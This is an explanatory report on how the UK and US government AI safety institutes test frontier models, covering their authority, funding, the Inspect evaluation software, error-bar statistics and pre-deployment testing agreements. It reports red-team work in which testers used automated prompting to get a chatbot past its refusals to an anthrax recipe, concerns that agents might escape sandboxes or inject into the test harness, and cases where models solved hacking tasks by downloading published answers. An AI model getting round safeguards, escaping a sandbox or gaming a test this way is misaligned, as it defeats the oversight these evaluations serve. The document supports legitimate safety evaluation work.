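# How government AI safety institutes shaped the testing of frontier AI without building models

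## What the institutes are and where their authority might come from

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), publishes methods for testing them and advises ministers on the results. It does not train or license these models. The laboratories that train them (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) decide for themselves when to release one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists a focus on safety, a place inside government and technical work as the distinguishing features of the early institutes. The British and American institutes are the best known. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, including France and Japan.

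The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which first housed the British institute, described the institute's role in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Staff would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Early evaluations would cover how much a model could help criminals or weapon-makers, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards (the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests), and abilities that might let a system escape human control.

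A New York Times report of May 2026, which The Indian Express ran in India as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes one such test. Four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. It refused when they asked in various ways. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. After a test like this, the team shares its results with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

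DSIT said in 2023 that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, questioned these limits in the House of Commons in May 2026. Westminster Brief records her saying that the institute's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. It is hard to see how the institute could have prevented this, since testers without a veto can only warn the company, tell a minister or publish their findings.

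### Founding, powers and money

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. On 2 November 2023, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute and kept its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The UK government's press release that day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, already mentions a partnership with an American counterpart. The American institute dates from the same month. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that it was created under an executive order of President Biden and sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

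Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

Neither institute can make a laboratory hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill. The US center works through voluntary agreements. Its parent department has coercive powers, and in 2026 it used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But the center had only a peripheral part in that decision, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The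 center's state backing therefore did not give it the government's power to coerce a laboratory.

UK AISI has a much larger budget than the US center. DSIT's research spending plans give it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029–30. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says the institute has over 100 technical staff, who have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The US center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios differ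 mostly because Transformer adds about $5 million a year from a federal modernization loan to the US figure.

The gap may widen, because in October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. If all of it falls within the four-year plan, it raises the total by half. The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. When the government broke up DSIT in July 2026, it transferred UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Neither the funding nor the move gave the institute a new legal power over companies.

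### What would count as an evaluation norm

An evaluation norm is a shared expectation about how to test models, who should test them, when, and what the testers should report. People can easily claim that a norm exists, but proving it is hard because norms aren't always written down. Four kinds of evidence can help show that one exists.

- Other people use the institute's tool. DSIT's annual report makes a claim of this sort when it describes Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, as an international reference point. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, since anybody can pick up free software and ignore everything else its makers believe about testing.
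- Others copy the method. They run the same kind of test, perhaps with tools of their own, because they think it measures the right thing. That takes more effort than a download and so tells more. Copying the organisation is something else again: a government can open an institute on the British pattern and test very little.
- Laboratories report results by it, usually in a system card, the document that a laboratory publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. The laboratory still chooses what goes in the card.
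- A rule requires it. Once a statute or a binding standard demands a test, the practice no longer depends on anyone's good opinion of the testers.

DSIT observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems were taking place inside the top companies. A practice that institutes and laboratories now share may therefore have begun in the laboratories and been copied by the institutes. To credit an institute with a norm, we would want evidence that the institute used the practice first, or at least that a laboratory changed what it does after the institute's work appeared.

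### State, staff or consent

If the institutes have influence, it must come from something other than the power to give orders, which they lack. People who write about them have pointed to the state behind them, the expertise of their staff and the consent of the laboratories. Few of these writers set out to test one explanation against another, but their arguments imply different predictions.

If authority comes from **state backing**, an institute should gain influence when a statute gives it duties, lose influence when its budget shrinks, and have the most influence in tests that draw on classified knowledge, such as tests for help with weapons. DSIT argued in its founding paper that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, before either institute existed, argues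 that voluntary certification may go some way but will probably fall short unless government steps in, for example by empowering a supervisory authority to identify and punish non-compliance or by licensing the deployment of frontier models. This is advice about what governments should build, but it also contains a forecast that testing without sanctions will not bind companies enough.

Transformer makes a similar argument about CAISI. The center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Yet nobody in the federal government or at the laboratories is legally required to listen to them, and the administration was able to sideline them. Transformer proposes setting the center's role in statute and giving it more money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects a more modest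 gain from the bill then before Congress, which he says would let the center do what it already does "a little bit better".

The argument has some force, because it shows expertise failing to produce influence. But it is hard to reconcile with the British case, since UK AISI also has no regulatory powers and yet, by Transformer's own account, appears to have more influence across its government. If state backing explains the difference, UK AISI's influence must come from money and closeness to ministers much more than from law.

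If an institute's authority comes from its **expert staff**, its good methods should spread even to places where it has no access or political weight, and they should weaken when the people who made them leave. Kristina Fort of Pivotal Research partly takes this view in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). She argues that the institutes are well placed to help set standards because they have in-house technical expertise, an international mandate, the power to convene people and standing as government bodies. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, emphasises the staff more. It describes more than 100 technical staff who came from universities, safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of them taking a pay cut, to work for an agency with no commercial stake in the result.

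Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the people who try to make a system fail), told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. No regulator had to order a repair. A company that doesn't want its safeguards to fail in public has reason to take a competent finding seriously, regardless of who employs the testers.

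If an institute's authority comes from **laboratory consent**, its influence should end when its access ends, however capable its staff or generous its funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closest to this position. They call UK AISI highly effective but note that its operating model centres on seeing the most advanced models before release, which companies allow out of goodwill. They also think this arrangement has been under threat. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the more general argument that laboratories design their own voluntary safety commitments, define the risks and select the evaluation criteria. An institute that tests by invitation would then be examining what the laboratory has decided to show.

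The same paper notes that Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require, without consulting government bodies. This is decent evidence that a laboratory can change its commitments without asking the government. It is weaker evidence about the institutes' influence, since a company can write its policy alone and still let outsiders change how it tests.

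These explanations are hard to separate because state backing, expert staff and the laboratories' consent each tend to produce the others. State money attracts staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts the US center needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that recruiting them even for "tours of duty" takes resources, according to FedScoop. Expert staff help win consent, since a laboratory has more reason to open a model to people who might find a flaw its own team missed. Consent also helps to keep staff, and the AI Security Institute advertises priority access to top models as a benefit of working there. The state can also obtain consent directly. The prime minister announced in 2023 that leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems.

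The AI Security Institute says it was designed as a startup in government, combining the authority of the state with private-sector expertise. Jade Leung brings both. She led the governance team at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A laboratory that takes her call would find it difficult to say whether it is listening because she is a former colleague or because she represents the British government.

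One successful test therefore does little to show where an institute's authority comes from. In April 2026, Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos, but no other government organisation outside the United States. That access could be explained by state backing, given the institute's budget, by its staff, given its red team, or by consent, since Anthropic chose to grant it.

We can learn more about the institutes' authority when one of its possible sources changes and the others stay roughly the same, such as when a government blocks access but the staff remain, or a leader leaves but the budget stays flat. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also help because testing them requires no permission from the developer. UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released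 four to seven months earlier. If other testers adopt the institute's method for measuring that gap, the two developers' consent cannot explain why they did.

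## Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software

Inspect is the free software that UK AISI uses to run many of its tests of frontier models. Testers in other countries can use it without permission from the British government or a laboratory, so the laboratories' consent probably doesn't explain its spread.

Inspect does work that every testing team would otherwise have to do for itself. To test whether a model can break into a computer, a team has to set the problem, let the model try commands, keep those commands away from real machines, decide whether the attempt succeeded and record it. This is manageable for one problem and one model, but it gets hard with several hundred problems and a dozen models, when the results have to be comparable.

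### How a test runs

A test starts with a dataset, typically a table with one task in each row. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the main guide to the software, each row holds a prompt and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. In one sample row, the prompt is a question about how to store passwords for an authentication system, and the target is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. Because the dataset is set before the run, every model gets the same problems, and nobody can decide what counts as correct after reading an answer.

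The next component, the solver, produces an answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and keeps the reply. For a hacking task, the solver is usually an agent, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Inspect's built-in agent follows a loop called ReAct: the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as the command line, reads the result, and repeats until it submits an answer. A tester can replace this agent with a commercial one, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, without changing the dataset. Because a score depends on the agent software as well as the model, a tester can change only the solver to see how much of a result comes from elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability.

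The guide's example of an agent test is a capture-the-flag problem, in which the model must find a hidden string of text on a Linux machine. The agent gets a command line and Python, at most 30 messages, and up to three submissions. A model allowed three submissions will pass some tasks that it would fail with one, so two teams that use the same problems but different limits are running different tests.

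The model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that other sandboxes were too restrictive for the institute's purposes. Some, for example, could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. The toolkit offers Docker containers for getting started, Kubernetes for larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests. The tester decides separately which tools the agent may use, how strongly to protect the host computer, and which networks the agent can reach.

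UK AISI wrote that it was mainly worried at the time about agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, though it was increasingly testing whether agents could escape. It also warned that an agent inside the sandbox might one day use an injection attack to reach Inspect's own code. A sandbox's safety depends on its settings, which the people responsible for each test have to choose.

Finally, a scorer grades the answer. For a capture-the-flag problem, it only has to check whether the submission contains the right string. Free text is harder to grade, because a plain text comparison would mark 3+2x wrong if the expected answer were 2x+3. Inspect can therefore use a model to judge whether the two are equivalent. In the guide's password example, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names a different grader. This default is convenient but questionable, because a model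 that gets a question wrong may also miss the error when grading.

### Checking another team's result

Inspect logs every test by default, including tests that crash. UK AISI's *Log Files* lists what the log contains: the test, the model, the solver's steps and settings, the number of tokens used, and each task's input, output, target and score. A reader can go through the messages and scoring decisions one by one in a viewer, as UK AISI's *Log Viewer* describes. The log also records later changes to its labels and metadata, and the source of each change.

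Suppose one institute reports that a model solved 45% of a set of tasks and another reports 30%. If each publishes only its percentage, the second team would have to repeat the whole test to find out why they disagree. By exchanging logs, the second team can check whether the first allowed more tokens or submissions, grade the same answers with a different model, and see which tasks the results differ on. A common log format also saves institutes from writing a new program to read each partner's files.

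Reading logs can also reveal that a model solved a task without using the skill being tested. CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In one case GPT-5 downloaded someone's write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag it found there. The flag was correct, so a scorer that checks only for the flag would have counted this as hacking ability.

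Other organisations have built on the log format. Transluce, which makes Docent, a tool for searching agents' transcripts, provides functions that import Inspect's log files directly, according to Transluce's *Inspect*. But a test on weapons or an unreleased model will often produce a log that its owner can't share, so outsiders see only a single percentage score.

### Why the standard error depends on what counts as one observation

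Suppose a tester gives a model 40 tasks, the number in Cybench, and runs each ten times. The model succeeds in 180 of the 400 runs, or 45%. A second model, tested the same way, succeeds in 55%. To know whether the second model is really better, we need the standard error, an estimate of how far a measured average typically falls from the true one.

The simplest calculation treats the 400 runs as independent:

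√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

But ten runs of the same task don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about a model's general ability. The model may solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A better approach is to work out the success rate on each task first and then treat the 40 rates as the data. If they have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is:

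35 ÷ √40 ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

This changes the comparison between the two models. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error of the 10-point gap is about 3.5 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 17, so the second model looks better. If each standard error is 5.5 points, the interval runs from about −5 to 25, and the first model could still be the better one.

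Running each task more often barely makes the estimate more precise. With 100 runs of each task instead of ten, the first calculation would give a standard error of 0.8 points, but the second would still give about 5.2, because the extra runs add information only about the same 40 tasks. To halve the error, the tester needs around four times as many tasks.

Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics by CAISI and another part of the agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If the tester cares only about these 40 tasks, the variation between tasks isn't a source of error, and the figures above imply a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the tester wants to measure hacking ability more generally, the standard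 error is 5.5 points. The figure of 2.5 is wrong for both purposes. Governments that test frontier models nearly always want to measure general ability, since real attackers won't restrict themselves to the test set.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question to get a more precise comparison from the same runs. The tester subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each task and analyses the 40 differences. These usually vary less than the scores do, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 18, so the second model again looks better. This calculation needs each model's result on every task, so it can be done from an Inspect log but not from published averages.

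By default, Inspect averages the repeated attempts at each task before computing the standard error, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, so in this example it would report 5.5 points. If the tester turned averaging off, it would report 2.5. Inspect also has a setting for clusters of related tasks, such as several that involve the same vulnerable program. Another testing framework, lm-evaluation-harness, uses only the first attempt at each task by default, according to its *Scoring and Metrics* page. With 40 tasks, it would ignore 360 of the 400 runs and give a standard error of about 8 points.

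For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested models on 285 capture-the-flag challenges and gave standard errors of just under 3 points, which is what one gets by counting each challenge once. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, a gap too small to show which model is better at these challenges without a task-by-task comparison. The gap between Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at 48.4%, and GLM-5.2, at 39.3%, is just large enough to show that Opus 4.8 is better at them.

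### From a government team to an open-source project

J.J. Allaire, a staff engineer at the institute, led the development of Inspect. He had worked on RStudio and Quarto, popular open-source tools for data analysis and technical publishing. The institute released Inspect on 10 May 2024, after Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, approved it. The UK government's press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), said that this would allow "a consistent approach" to safety evaluations around the world, and that no state-backed body had released a safety testing platform for wider use before.

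The institute chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, argued that openness would build trust by letting outsiders review the institute's methods, and would influence the standards and practices of others in the market. He was describing his own project in the year of its release, so his account is better evidence of the institute's hopes than of the results.

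Inspect gained a companion collection, Inspect Evals, with more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and agents' abilities. UK AISI has described it as containing over 1,000 evaluations, perhaps because that figure counts parts of larger tests separately. The collection saves testers from rewriting published tests and introducing small differences in the process. Many of the tests come from elsewhere. For example, OpenAI created FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems, and UK AISI made a version that runs in Inspect. In such cases, the institute spreads a laboratory's choice of what to measure along with its own method of running the test.

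In June 2026, the institute published more of the system around Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* explains that teams tend to develop this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. The Playbook divides it into five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework itself, which is meant to make results reproducible and comparable between companies' models.
- Isolate covers sandboxes and how to match their strength to the risk of a test.
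- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets an organisation audit those calls and control what they cost.
- Run is the platform on which researchers work, with their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale covers the supercomputing needed to host the largest open-weight models.

UK AISI suggests other organisations could use these layers as a reference for "building their own AISI". It is too early to tell whether many will, because the Playbook is so recent.

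People outside government now help develop Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to its main code. Allaire is now a founder of Meridian Labs, which UK AISI names as Inspect's co-developer. Meridian also maintains tools for analysing transcripts, drawing charts and managing large numbers of runs. Allaire seems to have taken part of the project with him when he moved and kept building it, so Inspect still benefits from his expertise, but the institute has to share control over its direction.

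### Who uses it, and for how much

The best-documented user outside the UK is the US center, CAISI. It reported using Inspect's built-in ReAct agent to run the agent tests when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used UK AISI's version of FrontierScience. It also rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect. This test, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. A team that was only trying out Inspect would be unlikely to put in the effort of rewriting someone else's test for it.

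CAISI chose Inspect when it could have built its own framework, which suggests that the software was good enough to adopt from another country. Quality may not have been the only reason. UK AISI says it helped CAISI adopt the sandboxes, so the American testers didn't have to learn Inspect alone.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models complete long tasks, built its cloud testing platform, Hawk, on Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code. In a statement that UK AISI published with the Playbook, Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

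Apollo Research, a British firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, retired its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new tests on it. Apollo valued features "which would take us months to build ourselves", especially secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This account comes from UK AISI, which made Inspect and has an interest in promoting it, though it quotes Apollo's reasons. Replacing a working framework takes a lot of work, so if the account is right, it is good evidence that Inspect does something better than Apollo's own framework did.

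Several other organisations have built extensions for Inspect. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists a sandbox from the Vector Institute in Canada, a tool from Hugging Face for running tests on its computers, and a framework from Redwood Research for experiments on controlling AI systems. An extension shows that its developers thought Inspect had enough users to justify the work, but not how often people use the extension.

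The evidence that other governments and companies use Inspect is weaker. UK AISI says in its Playbook announcement that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect and the sandboxes, but doesn't name them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national safety institutes use Inspect. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, describes Inspect and its related packages as the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools. He directs the institute and gives no figures, and there may not be many other government-backed evaluation tools.

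Beaumont also says that companies use these tools, again without naming any. One version of UK AISI's list of extensions credits Anthropic with Petri, a framework for testing hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and the chip company Groq with OpenBench, a collection of benchmarks. Another version lists Inspect Petri under Meridian. The lists show at most that people at Anthropic wrote a research tool that works with Inspect, not that Anthropic uses Inspect for the results in its system cards.

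### Whether shared software sets a norm

An obvious objection is that people use Inspect because it saves them time. Two teams can share the framework and still disagree about which abilities matter, how hard to push a model and what to publish. Inspect makes it easy for them to test differently, since each team can replace the agent, the scorer and the statistics.

CAISI's own statements lend some support to this view. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to testing and wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". That was almost two years after the release of Inspect. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets,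 all of which testers choose for themselves in Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire Inspect, wrote in November 2026 that it could become the industry standard, which implies that it hadn't yet.

If most people leave most settings alone, whoever chooses the defaults decides how a great many tests work, including tests by people who have never thought about the choice. Inspect produces a log by default, and its default standard error treats the task as the unit, which makes it harder to claim a difference between two models on the basis of many repeated runs. For some of the sandboxing software, the institute asks users to do more than accept defaults. In the notes to UK AISI's *inspect-k8s-sandbox 0.4.0* (2026), it expects its Kubernetes plugin to be useful to other organisations "if they adopt some of our conventions".

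This reply seems right about logs, because a team that already has a detailed record of every run is much more likely to reread it, or hand it to a partner, than one that would first have to build a recording system. It is less convincing about statistics. CAISI's standard errors fit Inspect's default, but competent statisticians would probably have chosen the same unit without the software. To show that the default mattered, we would need to find testers who changed their method when they switched to Inspect, but the published accounts from Apollo and METR are about features and infrastructure.

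By default, Inspect scores a detected refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and keeps both in the total, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. If a model solves 16 of 40 tasks, fails 16 and refuses the other eight, Inspect would report 40%, while a tester who left out the refusals would report 50%. The lower figure fairly describes what the model does when asked, but it may understate what the model can do, which is what a capability evaluation is supposed to measure.

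No scoring rule can fix this, because nobody knows how the model would have done on the tasks it refused. CAISI reduced the problem in its GLM-5.2 assessment by running the capability tests of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on versions without the system-level safeguards that are switched on in the public versions. UK AISI can give any tester the software to run such a test, but the tester still has to get a version without those safeguards from the model's developer.

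## Pre-deployment tests with the laboratories, 2024 to 2026

An institute can test a closed model before its release only if the developer agrees. These pre-deployment tests are an institute's best chance to change a product before the public uses it, but they depend on developers' consent more than anything else the institutes do.

### The promises of 2023

In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street and got each of them to agree to let British officials test the company's latest models before release. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), no other country had reached such an agreement. Sunak announced the agreement that June, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

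The companies had promised "early or priority access", a phrase they had negotiated with officials without settling the technical details. The officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would have let them study its inner workings as well as its answers. The laboratories refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, because other governments might then ask for the same. The officials soon saw that a chat interface would be enough for the tests they had in mind, and privately conceded that they should never have asked for the weights.

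Testing on a company's own computers raised another problem, because staff who could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. TIME reports that, as a compromise, the laboratories agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and to let individual testers stay anonymous, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed advice on one can do the same for a dangerous virus.

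The prime minister's backing secured a promise of access, but the laboratories ultimately decided what kind.

More companies joined at the Bletchley summit that November. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists nine, including Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and describes an arrangement for government agencies to test new models before and after deployment. In May 2024, the AI Security Institute described what seems to be the same agreement more vaguely, writing that the companies had agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations".

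The companies and the institute were already at odds in February 2024, when people close to the companies told the Financial Times that the tests did not legally bind the companies to change or delay a product, and that the institute should work faster. China Daily, which relayed the story, quoted a reply from Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who wrote that companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, and that the institute was "putting that into practice".

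That spring, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Others at the laboratories worried that testing could leak intellectual property and delay releases.

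The newsletter took this as a strong sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Some of its readers doubted that the companies had made a commitment. One could not find the text of an agreement, but noticed that none of the companies had denied making one when Politico asked. This reader concluded that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but not a specific written promise. That seems fair, because "early or priority access" doesn't name a model or set a deadline, so a company could delay access for a long time without clearly breaking its word.

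Several laboratories became more cooperative within months. Anthropic let UK AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to models before release. The reason is hard to identify because the institutes were also changing. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the British and American institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them, and by May the British technical team had more than 30 researchers. The partnership with the American institute may have answered objections like Meta's, but it can't explain everything, since Anthropic gave the British institute a model two months before it signed with the American one.

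### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes published their first joint pre-deployment test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. They published a second, of OpenAI's o1, on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. The models and their scores are now long out of date, but the tests are still worth studying because the institutes described their methods in unusual detail.

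US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes compared the new model with the previous Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The comparison helps show what a release would add, because anyone who wanted to misuse AI could already use the older models.

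For o1, the institutes covered the same areas except safeguards, and added the upgraded Sonnet to the reference models, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both times they had access for only "a limited period", and they did not say how long. They gave each company their findings before it released the model.

The main scores are below. Where a cell has two figures, the institutes' summary gives the first and their technical report gives the second.

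| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking tasks (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% / 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% / 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

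On the hacking tests, a model gets credit for a task if any of its ten attempts succeeds. This suits hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. It also makes scores look higher. By this measure, o1 solved 45% of the American tasks, but only 35% of its individual attempts succeeded.

Many of the differences in the table amount to only a few tasks. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) list 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks, which require the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience. The new Sonnet's score of 36% therefore means it solved five tasks, and the older Sonnet's 29% means it solved four. By the method in the previous section, the standard error of such a score is about 13 percentage points, so the difference is almost no evidence of which model is better at hacking.

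o1's lead on the American hacking tasks is a little more convincing. It solved 18 of the 40, including every task that any reference model solved, while the best reference model solved 14. If the two models were equally able, the four tasks on which they differed would all favour o1 about one time in sixteen. Three of o1's successes were cryptography problems that no other model solved, and the institutes singled out cryptography as the one area where o1 had clearly gained. On most other tests, it performed about as well as the reference models.

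In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical research, such as how to fix a laboratory protocol or interpret a DNA sequence. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on most of the question sets. With Python and standard biology packages, it slightly outperformed the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but the tools made no clear difference to its answers on cloning. Testing Sonnet only without tools would have underestimated its ability on sequences, which is a good argument for testing models with the tools their users will have.

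The institutes cautioned that their results don't indicate whether a model is safe or fit for release. They spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user might get better results from the model. They also tuned their agent software mainly for the two Sonnets, which may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. The version of o1 they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in the o1 report that they adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but that a version better suited to tools might still have scored higher.

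The US institute's November and December results on improving machine-learning models are hard to compare. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in November. In December it was one of the reference models, yet the best score among them was 49%. The institute may have left Sonnet out of this comparison, changed the test or got a worse result from it on a second run.

Most of the test questions came from outside the institutes. The 40 public hacking tasks came from Cybench, which Stanford University researchers had compiled from four professional-level hacking competitions, and UK AISI adapted just over half of its software and reasoning task families from METR. The institutes also added their own material, such as 32 private British hacking tasks, which a model is less likely to have seen in training. They could get help from other parts of government too. For example, experts from the National Security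 Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The most novel thing about these tests was probably that governments ran them before the models were released and published the scores under the models' names.

### How a test runs

The process starts with a voluntary agreement. Beaumont notes that by the end of 2025 the British government had signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. In May 2026 it announced a research partnership with Microsoft, and the US center signed new agreements the same month.

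The institute then does as much as it can before the model arrives. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains that staff design the experiments, decide how to score them and draft a report in advance. This saves time if the release is close and makes it harder to pick a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results. Each company and each test gets a code name, and only people on a named list can see the details.

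The institute asks the developer for both the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but lacks the training to refuse harmful ones. It also asks to switch other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a particular kind of task.

The helpful-only version shows what the model could do with requests that the public version refuses. A failure of the safeguards wouldn't matter much unless this version can help with a dangerous experiment. If it can, only the safeguards keep the public version from helping, so the testers should try as hard as they can to break them.

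The institute also wants to talk to the company's own testers, who know the model best, and to see their internal test results. This is sensible, because an outsider with two weeks could easily miss a trick that the developer has known for months. But it makes the quality of the independent test depend partly on how much the company chooses to share.

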